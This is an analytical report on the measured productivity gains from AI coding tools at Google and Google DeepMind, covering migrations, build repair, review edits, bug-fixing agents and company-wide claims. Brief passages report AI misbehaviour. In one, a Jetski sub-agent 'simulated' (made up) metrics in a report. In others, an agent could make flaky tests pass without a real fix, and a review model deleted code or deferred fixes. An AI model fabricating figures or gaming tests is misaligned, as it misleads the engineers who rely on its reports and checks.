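Another program, CHAMP, runs the new versions on Arm machines and withdraws any that crash or malfunction. CHAMP automates part of the rollout, which people had to handle with the identifier system. Early on, 5% of code owners refused the change. In the final phase, Google avoided the review bottleneck by approving the changes centrally, without asking each team. This was sensible only because the changes were nearly identical and carried little risk.

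An AI agent called CogniPort handles some of the remaining work. When a build or test fails on Arm, it reads the error, edits the code and tries again. To evaluate it, Christopher and colleagues undid each of 245 past changes and let the agent try to fix the resulting failure. It succeeded 30% of the time. In a December 2026 update to *At Google, the future is multiarch* (Ranganathan and Dobson, 2025), Google reports that newer Gemini models raised the success rate to 73.5%.

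The true rate of correct fixes may be lower, since a fix counts as a success if it passes the tests. The benchmark also contains only changes that the team could undo cleanly. By December 2026 Google had moved about 60,000 packages, which account for around 75% of its server computing, but it hasn't published how much time AI saved or how many packages needed CogniPort.

The table shows what each saving is compared with.

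| Migration | Scale | AI's share | Time saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads identifiers (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues) | Dozens of identifier types | 80% of submitted modifications | 50%, including review and landing | Similar work without a language model, by engineers' estimate |
| 39 identifiers (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues) | 595 changelists | 69% of edited characters | 50% | Earlier manual migrations, by developers' estimate |
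| JUnit3 to JUnit4 | 5,359 files | 87% of AI code submitted unchanged | Not reported | No baseline |
| Joda-Time to java.time | Thousands of uses, unfinished | Not reported | 89%, small clusters only | Manual work, by technical leads' estimate |
| TensorFlow to JAX, production models | Two models | Not reported | 84% and 88%, up to a trainable model | Expert's time on the same model |
| TensorFlow to JAX, open-source models | Small models | Not reported | 41% | Manual work, by experts' estimate |
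| x86 to Arm | About 60,000 packages | Not reported | Not reported | No baseline |

### Why migrations suit AI, and other work less so

A migration repeats the same kind of edit many times, so the time saved adds up to more than the time spent setting up the AI. If an engineer spends 200 hours writing and testing the prompts and checks for a migration, and the result saves 15 minutes a file, it takes 800 files to recover those hours. The JUnit migration had more than 5,000 files, but most changes at Google affect far fewer.

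An index or a search can also list most of the places to change in advance. In most migrations the software should behave the same afterwards, so the old program serves as a specification and its tests can catch many mistakes. For a new feature, someone first has to decide what it should do, and there may be no tests yet.

AI did worse in the parts of the migrations that met these conditions less fully. It struggled with tests that mixed several flags, and it left out more of the JAX models as they got larger. Christopher and colleagues list fast processor-specific code among the hardest parts of the Arm migration to automate, because such code must do more than build and pass its tests. So there is little reason to expect AI to halve the time spent on work with vague goals or no good tests.

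In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for known patterns of inefficient code and has a language model rewrite them. Google has submitted more than 6,400 of the system's changes, with a success rate in production above 99.5%. Kini and colleagues estimate that this saves 500,000 processor cores a quarter, which is a saving in computing rather than in engineers' time.

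Engineers spend only part of their time on migrations, so halving that time frees a much smaller share of their working day, and some of the savings don't free any time. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues write that AI let Google finish complex migrations that had stalled for years. Google might have left those migrations unfinished without AI, so the benefit is a better codebase, and engineers didn't get back the hundreds of engineer-years that the manual work was estimated to take.

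Coding agents may make it worthwhile to automate smaller migrations, because the agents need less set-up. *Google automates dual-write database migration to Spanner* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google's finance engineers used an agent to update the code for a database move across just over 30 components, and that this cut months from the work. Google gave no measured baseline for the saving. Engineers did have a reliable way to check the migration, because the software wrote the same data to the old and new databases during the move and they could verify that the two matched.

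## How much time do AI tools save in code review and repair?

The best evidence that AI saves Google's engineers time in everyday work comes from an experiment covering all of its developers, and the saving was small. Developers who had a tool for repairing broken builds spent about 2% less active time on each changelist and submitted about 2% more changelists. For its other review and repair tools, Google has mostly published how often engineers use them and how often the output is correct. Some of these tools may save more time than build repair does, but Google hasn't published measurements that would show it.

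### Repairing broken builds

A missing semicolon or a type error deep inside a C++ template can break a build. Google also runs some checks for likely bugs during the build, so code that compiles can still fail.

To train the model, Google searched its logs for cases where a build failed and a later build in the same workspace succeeded. Each case includes the broken code, the error messages and the edit that fixed them, and the model learns to predict the edit. When an engineer's build breaks, the model generates a fix, and filters remove it if it has common problems, such as security vulnerabilities. Otherwise, the editor offers the fix to the engineer, who can preview it and then apply or discard it.

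Google gave the tool to a random half of its developers for 11 weeks. Google Research reports that developers with the tool spent about 2% less time coding each changelist before review, spent about 2% less time on it after sending it for review, and submitted about 2% more changelists per week. All three differences were statistically significant, but its post gives no confidence intervals.

The three results are consistent, since 2% less time per changelist leaves time for about 2% more changelists. An author works on a change for about an hour after sending it for review, and 2% of that is just over a minute.

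The averages include people who had the tool and never used it. After the full launch, about 34% of developers who hit a broken build in a given month applied at least one AI fix. If a third of those with access had accounted for the whole effect, their average gain would have been about 6%. The share who used the tool at some point in the 11 weeks was probably higher, so the average gain per user was probably smaller.

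Engineers with the tool may instead have made their changelists 2% smaller, which would produce the same three results without saving any time. Google doesn't report changelist sizes. But there's no obvious reason why a tool that fixes builds would make people split up their work, so a real saving is more likely.

#### Did the repairs make the code less safe?

Google found no detectable difference between changelists with and without AI repairs in how often engineers rolled them back or how often they caused new sanitizer failures. Sanitizers are programs that detect problems such as memory corruption.

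This comparison is weaker than the time comparison because engineers chose when to apply a fix. They might have accepted AI repairs mostly in simple code, which would hide some added risk. Comparing all the changelists from the two random halves would have avoided this problem but diluted any effect.

Rollbacks may also be too rare for Google to detect a small increase. If engineers normally roll back 1% of changelists (an invented figure), Google would need to compare about 160,000 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%. The post doesn't give the number of changelists compared, so we can't tell how large an increase Google could have missed.

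### Why 2% can be more informative than 21%

The build-repair experiment found a 2% time saving across all the work developers did over 11 weeks. That figure accounts for changes in which no build broke, for wrong suggestions, and for the time spent reading them. The 2024 randomized trial found a 21% time saving, but only on one logging task, and nobody knows how much of Google's work resembles that task.

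Suppose engineers spend 10% of their coding time fixing broken builds, and the tool shortens that work by 20%. A laboratory study in which everyone fixes a broken build would find a 20% saving, while an experiment on everyday work would find 2%. Both would be correct, but only the 2% figure measures what a company gains by installing the tool. In a company of 30,000 engineers, a 2% increase in changelists equals the number that 600 more engineers would submit.

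Measuring an effect this small requires a very large group. The trial with 96 engineers had a margin of error of about ±27 percentage points on the log scale. With 15,000 engineers in each group and the same variation between people, the margin would be about ±1.6 points. The margin shrinks further when each engineer submits many changelists, because easy and hard ones average out.

In their Transform Code study, Tabachnyk and colleagues also looked at ordinary work, comparing about 36,000 adopters with about 18,000 other engineers. They estimate that adopters submitted 17.5% more changelists per month (95% interval 15.9% to 19.0%). The interval accounts only for chance. Engineers decided for themselves when to start using the tool, so data from everyday work isn't enough on its own to show the tool's effect.

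Active coding time per changelist, adjusted for size, didn't change significantly. So unless their changelists got smaller, adopters must have spent more hours coding to submit more of them. Perhaps the tool reduced the time they spent on other work. Or perhaps they adopted it just as they moved from planning a project to writing it, when they would have submitted more changelists anyway.

Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. However, the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and the difference between them lasted for months, although it was largest in the first two. The tool therefore probably accounts for some of the 17.5%, but this estimate is less trustworthy than the much smaller one from the build-repair experiment.

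### From a reviewer's comment to an edit

*Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's AI tool for review comments works. In one example, a line of C++ stores a value through a pointer, and the reviewer asks the author to check first that the pointer isn't null. The system inserts this request into the code as a programmer's note above the line and adds an instruction to fix the review comments. If the file is too long for the model, the system cuts the lines farthest from the comment. The model returns an edit that puts the line inside an "if" statement, and the author can apply the edit with a click.

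The training data included about 60 million examples from code reviews. The model improved when the team trained it on comments that code authors had answered only with "Done", because the edits that followed usually did what the reviewer wanted. The team also had to filter out cases where the model responded to a comment by adding a note to fix the problem later, or by deleting the code in question.

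#### Coverage against accuracy

The model gives each edit a probability, and the system shows only edits above a threshold. Google sets the threshold so that a target share of the shown edits would be correct on past reviews. Lowering it covers more comments, but the added edits are correct less often than the average shown edit.

Suppose the tool handles 1,000 comments (the numbers here are again invented). At a target of 70%, it might show 200 edits, of which 140 are right. At 50%, it might show 400, of which 200 are right. Of the 200 extra edits, 60 (30%) are right and 140 are wrong. If a correct edit saves a minute and a wrong one wastes 15 seconds, lowering the target saves 25 minutes. If a wrong one wastes 30 seconds, the change loses 10 minutes.

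Google started with a target of 70%, but early users found this too cautious. Lowering the target to 50% increased the number of correct edits without making users less satisfied. In a second version, reviewers see the suggested edit while they type their comment and can reject it before the author sees it, so Google lowered the target again, to 40%.

The table shows what happened to the comments in each version.

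| Stage | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model is confident enough to suggest an edit | 34.3% of comments | 49.0% |
| Edit passes the reviewer | No such step | 33.1% |
| Author previews the edit | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Author applies the edit | 4.9% | 7.5% |

The headline result is that AI edits resolve 7.5% of reviewers' comments. That is the top of the weekly range since the second version's full launch (5.4% to 7.5%), so a typical week may have been somewhat lower. Chandra and Tabachnyk report that the share was above 8% by June 2024.

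Part of the improvement comes from giving reviewers more work. The second version makes six to seven suggestions for every edit an author applies, and reviewers are supposed to check them. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024), another Google study, describes time, especially expert developers' time, as the main resource that code review uses. Previews can also save reviewers time, for instance by giving the name of a library they only half remember. But if a reviewer does nothing, the edit still goes to the author labelled "Reviewed", so some edits may pass this step without anyone looking at them.

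#### Projected hours

Google Research wrote in May 2023 that it expected the tool to save hundreds of thousands of hours a year, and Frömmgen and colleagues repeat the projection. Neither publication explains the calculation.

The 2023 post also says that the tool helps resolve hundreds of thousands of comments a year. If the hours saved equaled the comments resolved, each resolved comment would save an hour, which is as long as an author typically spends on an entire review. Even saving 200,000 hours on 900,000 comments would mean saving 13 minutes on each. The 2024 paper mentions tens of millions of comments a year, which makes the projection easier to believe. With 20 million comments, AI would resolve 1.5 million, and each would have to save eight minutes to reach 200,000 hours.

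Eight minutes is a lot to save on a typo, but it is reasonable for an edit that spares the code's author from looking up an unfamiliar function. Frömmgen and colleagues found that the time code authors spend working grows almost in proportion to the number of comments. Google may have multiplied the average time per comment by the number of comments resolved. That would overstate the saving, because the comments a model can resolve are probably easier than average.

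The projected saving of 200,000 hours a year works out to less than seven hours for each of 30,000 engineers, or about 0.4% of their working time.

In 2023 Google announced a 12-week experiment across all its developers to measure the tool's effect on productivity. The 2024 paper reports how many edits engineers accepted, but doesn't report a measurement of how their time changed.

### Smart Paste

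Google has published only usage figures for Smart Paste, one of the features in the 2024 trial. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of developers use the feature every day and accept 45% of its suggestions. An accepted suggestion changes about 22 characters, so at a typing speed of 200 characters a minute, each suggestion shown saves about three seconds of typing on average, minus the time spent reading it. A suggestion that supplies the right import could save much more if the engineer would otherwise have to search for it.

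Smart Paste accounts for over 1% of the code written at Google. In June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk reported about 2%, but they used a formula that excluded pasted text. For code completion in March 2025, Tabachnyk and colleagues got 70.6% when they excluded pasted text and 28.7% when they included most of it. Because the choice of formula affects the percentage, the apparent fall from 2% to 1% doesn't mean that engineers were using Smart Paste less.

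The acceptance rate also depends on how suggestions are displayed and how engineers use them, not just on their quality. At first, a suggestion disappeared as soon as the engineer moved the cursor. When Google kept it on screen for at least two seconds, acceptance rose by 30.4%. Acceptance also rose over time without any change to the model, as engineers learned to accept a nearly correct suggestion and fix the rest themselves.

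Half an hour after engineers accept a suggestion, 58% of the characters it added are still in the file, compared with 54% for code completion. Engineers have deleted or replaced the rest, so editing offsets some of the typing that the AI saved.

### Fixing reported bugs

Fixing a bug from Google's issue tracker is harder, because someone first has to work out which code is responsible. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs that engineers had already fixed. People had reported 78 of them, and automated tools had reported the other 100. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search the code, read and edit files, and run tests. It had 20 separate attempts at each bug, with up to 25 steps per attempt.

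The researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests that reproduce the bug. They call it valid if they also judge, from reading the code, that it does the same thing as the engineers' own fix.

| Who reported the bug | Bugs | At least one patch passed the tests | At least one patch was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A tool that finds order-dependent tests | 50 | 68% | 24% |

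Passerine passed the tests for 93 of the 178 bugs but produced a correct patch for only 57. The gap is widest for order-dependent tests, which fail when they run in a particular sequence. The evaluation reran these tests only in the sequence that had exposed the bug, so an agent could make them pass in that sequence without removing the dependence, and they might still fail in another.

Even the stricter figures are an optimistic estimate of how many of its bugs Google could have handed to an agent at the time. The researchers selected bugs with reliable tests and fixes shorter than 150 lines, and excluded bugs whose reports included screenshots. They also counted a bug as a success if at least one of 20 attempts produced a correct patch, although in practice someone has to find that patch among the others. The study didn't measure how long engineers would have taken to find the correct patch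 or to fix the bugs themselves.

But Passerine was a deliberately simple agent, and its model is now several generations old. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) describes a version that Google has deployed on internal bugs. It skips reports that are too vague, discards patches that fail tests and sends an engineer at most one patch per bug. Engineers don't have to sort through 20 attempts, but they still have to catch wrong patches that pass the tests.

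### Newer tools for failing tests

FlowAgent, the agent by Ziftci and colleagues, tries to fix failing tests before the engineer returns to them. It works at a later stage than the build-repair tool and does not repair broken builds. Three experienced developers examined its fixes for 195 failures and judged 67% correct.

Engineers apply far fewer fixes than FlowAgent finds. Since October 2025, engineers have created about 2.57 million changes with failing tests. FlowAgent skipped 70% of these, including changes made by automated tools and changes whose tests were already failing. It found a fix that passed the tests for 421,818 of the remaining changes and posted one on 295,508. Engineers previewed the fix on 65,069 changes and applied it on 28,554, which is about 10% of the changes with a posted fix and about 1% of all changes with failing tests.

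Part of the problem is that fixes often arrive too late. The median successful fix takes just under 10 minutes, but a quarter of engineers edit their code again within seven minutes of a failure. The system discarded 30% of its successful fixes because the engineer had already changed or submitted the code.

These figures may understate FlowAgent's value, since an engineer can read its explanation of the failure and then write a different fix. They also leave out the 643 billion tokens FlowAgent has used, or about 22 million for each change on which an engineer applied a fix.

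AI diagnosis alone might save more time when the cause of a failure is hard to find. A failed integration test, which checks whether several components work together, typically leaves 16 log files with about 2,800 lines in total. Developers told Google that finding the cause often takes more than an hour and sometimes more than a day. *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Diagnose, which reads the logs and posts a likely cause in a median of 56 seconds. Three experts judged it right in 64 of 71 cases, and missing logs explained all seven errors.

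If Auto-Diagnose regularly replaces an hour of searching, it saves far more time per use than code completion or Smart Paste. But engineers still have to check the diagnosis and fix the fault, and Google hasn't reported how long they take with and without the tool.

| Tool | Latest published usage or accuracy | Published effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Build repair | 34% of developers with a broken build apply a fix in a given month | About 2% less active time per changelist, measured |
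| Review comments | Over 8% of comments resolved | Hundreds of thousands of hours a year, projected |
| Smart Paste | 45% of suggestions accepted | None |
| Passerine, 2025 study | Correct patch for 57 of 178 selected bugs | None |
| FlowAgent | Engineers apply about 10% of posted fixes | None |
| Auto-Diagnose | Correct cause for 64 of 71 failures | None |

Google ran another large randomized experiment in September 2025. Kini and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 with a version that Google had trained further on its own data, including resolved review comments and repaired builds. Over seven working days, 29,000 developers used one or the other, mostly through a coding agent. Developers with the customised model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation with the agent, and 17% more of the code they accepted survived into the submitted change. The customised model was clearly better for Google's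 work, but the experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves.

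## Has Google's engineering as a whole sped up?

Google's engineering as a whole has probably sped up, but by much less than some individual tasks have. In June 2025 Pichai estimated that AI had made engineering across the company about 10% faster. The figure is plausible, though he didn't explain how Google calculated it. The gain is likely larger now that many engineers use coding agents, but Google doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure since.

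### The 10% claim

Sundar Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "across the company, we've accomplished a 10% engineering velocity increase using AI" (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Lex Fridman Podcast). Fridman had asked how worried programmers should be about their jobs. Pichai called the increase in engineering velocity due to AI "the most important metric" and said that Google tries to measure it rigorously, though it is a "tough measure".

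He doesn't say what Google counts as velocity or when the comparison starts. To attribute an increase to AI, Google also has to estimate how fast its engineers would have worked without it. By 2025 this was hard to observe directly, because everyone who used Cider V had AI features in the editor.

Jaspan said in August 2026, more than a year after the interview, that there was still no way to measure velocity from the first idea to the release. The 10% figure must therefore cover only part of that process, or combine several partial measures.

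Pichai's figure may be based on changelists per engineer. In the Transform Code study by Tabachnyk and colleagues, adopters made up two-thirds of the engineers and submitted 17.5% more changelists than non-adopters. If the tool caused the whole difference, the average gain across all the engineers in the study would be about 12%. That is close to Pichai's figure, but it may be a coincidence. Google might also have added up the hours that engineers thought they had saved, which would be much weaker evidence of a speedup.

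It also matters whether Google measured output per engineer or in total. Pichai told Fridman that the company planned to hire more engineers the following year, and eWeek quotes a similar statement from the Bloomberg Tech conference, where he said that AI "allows us to do more". If each engineer gets 10% more done and Google has 5% more engineers, total output rises by 15.5%. If Google measured total output, the gain attributed to AI would include the new engineers' work.

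Even so, the 10% figure, which Pichai called "a massive number", is plausible. Build repair alone raised the number of changelists by about 2%, and five tools with effects of that size would together add about 10%.

Fridman, who programs on the side, seemed to expect more. He guessed that AI had made him about five times as productive. Both estimates could be right because, unlike an engineer at a large company, someone writing a small program alone spends most of the time on work that AI can speed up.

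### From one task to a whole job

Suppose AI affects a share *p* of an engineer's working time and makes that work *s* times as fast. The rest takes as long as before. If the engineer spends the time saved on the usual mix of work, total output grows by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a whole program runs when only one part of it is sped up. The denominator is the fraction of the original time that the same work now takes.

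For example, if coding is 30% of the job (an assumption, not a Google figure) and takes 21% less time with AI, as in the 2024 randomized trial, then *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 1/0.79, or about 1.27. The same work then takes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.79 = 0.937 of the original time, so engineers save about 6% of their time and get about 7% more done.

The trial's confidence interval, from 40% less time to 3% more, translates to between 14% more output and 1% less. Pichai's 10% is well within that range. If AI cuts the time for the work it affects by 21%, it would have to affect 43% of the job to raise output by 10%. If it affected only 30% of the job, it would have to cut the time for that part by 30%.

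The table shows how much output rises under other assumptions.

| Share of the job affected | 21% less time | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 18% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 12% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 178% | 400% |

If coding is 30% of the job, even an AI that did all of it instantly would raise output by only 43%. Beyond a certain point, using AI in other parts of the job helps more than making coding faster. Coding agents help with some of those parts, since they can also search for the relevant code, run tests and investigate failures.

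Each further cut of the same percentage also saves less time. After the first 21% cut in coding time, coding takes up only about 25% of the shorter working time, so a second 21% cut shortens the total by 5.3% instead of 6.3%.

A large speedup on a small part of the work also has a modest effect on total output. Pichai said the move to JAX went six times as fast. If migrations were 5% of all engineering work and every one sped up that much, total output would rise by about 4%.

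### How the rest of the job changes

The formula holds only if AI doesn't change how long the other parts of the job take. In practice, faster coding can slow them down. Suppose reviewing colleagues' code takes 15% of an engineer's time, and AI makes changelists longer or harder to follow, so that reviewing takes 10% more time. The 7% gain in output from the example above would then fall to 5%. If reviewing took 42% more time, the gain would disappear.

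Authors may also have to wait longer for a review. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the average time from sending a changelist to getting it back is the time the review takes, divided by the share of the time set aside for reviews that is free. If a review takes 30 minutes and reviewers are busy 80% of the time they set aside, an author waits an average of 30/0.2 = 150 minutes. With 10% more changelists, reviewers are busy 88% of that time, and the average wait rises to 30/0.12 = 250 minutes.

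Google's reviewers can spend more time reviewing when changes pile up, so the real effect is probably smaller, but this leaves them less time for their own projects. Engineers waiting for a review can work on something else, so the number of changes they finish in a week may not fall, but each change reaches users later. Google could therefore accurately report that engineers submit more code even if its products take just as long to ship.

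More changelists also mean more test runs. Agents add to the load by building and testing drafts that nobody submits. If Google doesn't add machines at the same rate, everyone waits longer, including engineers who don't use agents. In Jaspan and Green's experiment, builds that were just a few seconds faster eventually reduced the active time developers spent on small and medium changes, so slower builds could well increase that time.

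Rework is harder to count because it often falls on other people. If AI saves an engineer an hour on each of 20 changes, but one of them causes a fault that takes a colleague ten hours to trace, the net saving is ten hours, although the first engineer's logs would still show 20.

Engineers also spend time agreeing on what to build, planning with other teams and waiting for decisions. AI can write the code for a feature in an afternoon, but that doesn't make two teams agree on it any sooner. AI might still remove some of this work if it lets engineers make small changes to another team's code themselves instead of asking that team to do it.

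#### More ambitious projects

A company can also use faster engineering to attempt more, which a measure of speed may not capture. Pichai told Fridman that an engineer who became twice as productive would create more things. If a team saves a month on a product and uses it to build a feature it would otherwise have dropped, the product is better but the release date stays the same.

Free Press Journal gives one of Pichai's examples, the team behind the Gemini app for macOS. The team used Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, to go from an idea to a working prototype in a few days. A team that can build prototypes this quickly can try more ideas. But Pichai's example doesn't cover the time from prototype to release. If a finished app used to take six months, including three weeks for the prototype, building the prototype in three days would shorten the total time by less than 10%.

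#### Several agents at once

Agents working in parallel can increase the gain considerably. An agent may work more slowly than a person and still save that person time. According to Semafor, Pichai described engineers in April 2026 as supervising autonomous digital teams.

For example, an engineer might need an hour to write a change by hand. With an agent, the engineer might spend ten minutes explaining the change, wait an hour while the agent works, and spend another ten minutes checking the result. That takes 80 minutes if the engineer does nothing else while waiting. But an engineer who keeps four agents running can finish four changes every 80 minutes, or three an hour.

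The formula still works if *s* is the time the work takes by hand divided by the attention it needs with agents, here 60 minutes / 20 minutes = 3. If 30% of the job suits this approach, output rises by 25%. But switching between agents takes time. If the engineer needs five extra minutes to remember the details before explaining a change and another five before checking it, *s* falls to 2 and the gain to 18%. Adding agents also stops raising output once the engineer has no attention left, unless the agents need less of it.

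### The measures from October 2026

Pichai gave the closest thing Google has to a newer company-wide figure. He said that in the first four weeks of Gemini 4 Argon, a measure that was probably the number of changelists rose 30%, and rollbacks fell by about a third.

If engineers worked the same hours and spent the same share of them on changelists, a 30% rise in changelists would mean that each one took 23% less time. If AI affected only coding, and coding were 30% of the job, coding time would have to fall by 77%. If AI affected 60% of the job, the time spent on that work would have to fall by 38%. These savings would be in addition to any from earlier models. That would be a very large improvement for four weeks, given that all of Google's AI tools together had added only about 10% by mid-2025.

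There are reasons to think the new model made a large difference. 龙 quotes Pichai as saying that Google saw a steep inflection point after giving Argon to its developers, because it could solve problems that earlier models couldn't. Google's previous models also had room to improve. In July, *Google is not losing the AI race* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Pichai's admission on an earnings call that the company needed to do better at "coding and agentic coding". He was answering doubts about how Google compared with its competitors, but many of Google's own engineers rely on the same models.

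The number of changelists could also rise for reasons that have little to do with speed. Engineers may have split their work into smaller changes. Argon arrived in early autumn, so if Google compared October with a period that included the summer holidays, people returning to work would account for part of the increase.

Large automated changes could also contribute to the rise, but they probably explain only a small part of it. Dominguez reports that people used Argon on complex projects, some of which touched millions of lines of code. Google's tools can split one change of that size into thousands of changelists. But if 40,000 engineers each submit three changelists a week, a 30% increase would add 144,000 changelists over four weeks, far more than a few big projects would produce.

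The drop in rollbacks makes it less likely that engineers were simply submitting more bad code, but neither number measures how quickly Google finishes projects. Comparing the change with the 10% from 2025 would require Google to publish both figures using the same definition, preferably with several months of data.

### What engineers complain about

Some Google engineers give a less favourable account. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) draws on copies of Memegen posts and conversations with employees. The reporter saw dozens of memes critical of AI, and one employee estimated that colleagues had shared between the high hundreds and thousands of them in the past year.

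One of the more popular posts, with over 400 upvotes, is about a report written with Jetski, Google's internal AI coding tool. An employee asked where the report's metrics came from. According to Jetski's reply, a sub-agent had "simulated" the numbers, meaning it made them up instead of taking them from live systems. Another meme contrasts a cheerful author who used AI to generate massive changes with the miserable colleagues who have to review them.

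The employee who complained that the bottleneck had moved to tests, builds and reviews also blamed Google's relatively slow version control system. He said many colleagues had concluded that Google's infrastructure and engineering culture were meant to be stable and slow. If they are right, better models alone won't speed up the whole company. Google would also have to expand its infrastructure or relax some of its checks, and some of those checks presumably prevent serious mistakes.

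The same employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. He said he could easily generate 100 individual tasks with AI, but that finishing the job still needed human intervention and took as long as ever. His complaint about inflated estimates is the most important one for interpreting Google's numbers. If a project takes eight weeks and would have taken nine without AI, the true saving is 11%. If the engineer claims it would have taken twelve, the reported saving rises to 33%. Nobody can check that estimate, because nobody did the project without AI.

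One employee's account doesn't show that such pressure is common, and Pichai's 10% may not rely on estimates of this kind. But the account is another reason to put more weight on randomized comparisons.

Another employee said Google had cancelled a testing-related project and moved him to one about agents. He felt burnt out by the constant changes and was looking for another job. One case isn't enough to show that Google often neglects testing in favour of AI projects, but if it does, it could be making one of its bottlenecks worse.

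#### Complaints and averages

Memes can show that a particular failure happened and that other people recognise it, but not whether AI saves time on average. If AI saves an engineer 20 minutes on each of nine tasks and wastes an hour on the tenth, the engineer saves two hours overall, but the meme will be about the tenth task.

Upvotes don't solve this problem. Even if all 400 came from different engineers, they would represent about 1% of the 40,000 who used coding agents every week. Many others may have shared the view but not seen the post or voted on it, and some people probably upvoted it because it was funny. The employee who estimated the number of memes also said that memes spike around product announcements, model updates and breakdowns, so a wave of them may reflect irritation with the company's marketing as much as any change in the tools.

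Complaints can still reveal problems that a company's metrics miss. An author's coding time doesn't measure a reviewer's frustration, and an acceptance rate doesn't show whether the numbers in a report are real. Google could investigate the complaints by measuring how long changes wait for review, how long tests wait for a machine, and how much time colleagues spend correcting AI code. It could also survey a random sample of engineers, which would at least include the satisfied and the indifferent.

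Other reporting suggests that the benefits were uneven. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* quotes a Bloomberg article in which current and former employees, also anonymous, said that some engineers preferred Claude Code, a coding agent from Google's competitor Anthropic, while others struggled to adopt AI coding at all. Uneven benefits are compatible with a modest company-wide gain, even if engineers who saw no benefit have good reason to doubt it. For example, if half of Google's engineers got 20% more done and the other half gained nothing, the average gain would be 10%.

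Most of these complaints also predate Gemini 4 Argon, which may have fixed some of the problems with the code. But a better model wouldn't necessarily shorten the queue for reviews or tests, and could lengthen it if engineers submitted more changes.

Google responded to the criticism without giving productivity figures. A spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to test and criticise its internal tools and refines the tools in response. The spokesperson originally also called it critical to "maintain humans in the loop". According to a later note by the article's author, quoted in Willison (2026), Google asked the site to publish a slightly different version without that line. The note gives no reason for the change. If Google does intend to let some AI code through with less human review, the queues its engineers complain about could get shorter, but more mistakes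 might reach the codebase.

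## Has AI sped up AI development at Google DeepMind?

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speedup in its AI research and development, although AI was writing most of the lab's code. AI almost certainly sped up parts of the work. The main evidence against an overall speedup is a steady trend in an index of model capabilities, but that trend could have stayed steady while AI's contribution grew. In November the head of the lab said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, though both could be true.

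### What Google measured in the laboratory

The October finding comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In its part on machine learning research, the report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where end-to-end means the whole path from an idea to a better model. It also finds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. Most of the figures behind these findings have circulated through news accounts, which don't all agree on what was counted.

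| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of production code | Not given | Over 75% |
| Code changes with about 75% AI involvement | About 44% (April 2026) | 91% (September 2026) |
| Code changes produced by agents | 7.5% (April 2026) | 11.9% (September 2026) |
| Success on 74 internal engineering tasks | 27% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | About half (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Production code usually means code that runs in products and regular systems, so the first figure may leave out scripts that researchers write for a single experiment. That figure is close to the 75% that Pichai announced for the whole company in April.

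#### What the 88% describes

About 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). One commentary applies the 88% only to changes that agents wrote. The newspaper is very probably right that the figure covers all code changes, because subtracting the agents' 11.9% from 100% leaves 88.1%. If the commentary were right, agents would have finished only about 1.4% of all changes without help (12% of their 11.9%).

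Even the 11.9% probably involved people to some extent. Someone presumably gave the agent its task, and a colleague may have reviewed the result.

The share of changes that were mostly AI's work but still had a person steering or contributing rose from about 37% in April to about 79% in September, assuming the table counts all of the agents' own changes among those with heavy AI involvement. So AI took over much of the writing in five months, but the share of changes that needed a person throughout fell only from 92.5% to 88.1%. If people handled the same number of changes as before, the laboratory could submit about 5% more in total. Any larger gain has to come from people spending less time on each change they steer, which these shares don't measure.

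*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), a report on a workshop about automating AI research, describes two views of AI's growing role in the laboratories. Some observers see it as a sign that fully automated research is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Google's figures give some support to both views. The 79% looks like the use of a very good tool, while the 11.9% is closer to automation and is growing.

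Two months' figures are a weak basis for judging how fast agents' share of changes is growing. The share will reach half in 2030 if it keeps rising by 0.9 percentage points a month, or around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by the same proportion each month, which would double it every seven or eight months.

#### Seventy-four tasks and twelve leaders

With 74 tasks, a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Argon leads Gemini 3.7 Flash by about 23 points, which is probably not due to chance. But Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper models, so the comparison reflects the difference in model size as well as progress between generations.

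When an agent's success rate rises, the time it saves can rise by a larger proportion. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes (both numbers are invented). If the agent fails, the engineer does the whole task by hand. An agent that succeeds 27% of the time saves about 15% of the engineer's time on average, and one that succeeds half the time saves about 38%. The success rate has not quite doubled, but the time saved is more than two and a half times as large, because the engineer spends the same 15 minutes on the agent in both cases.

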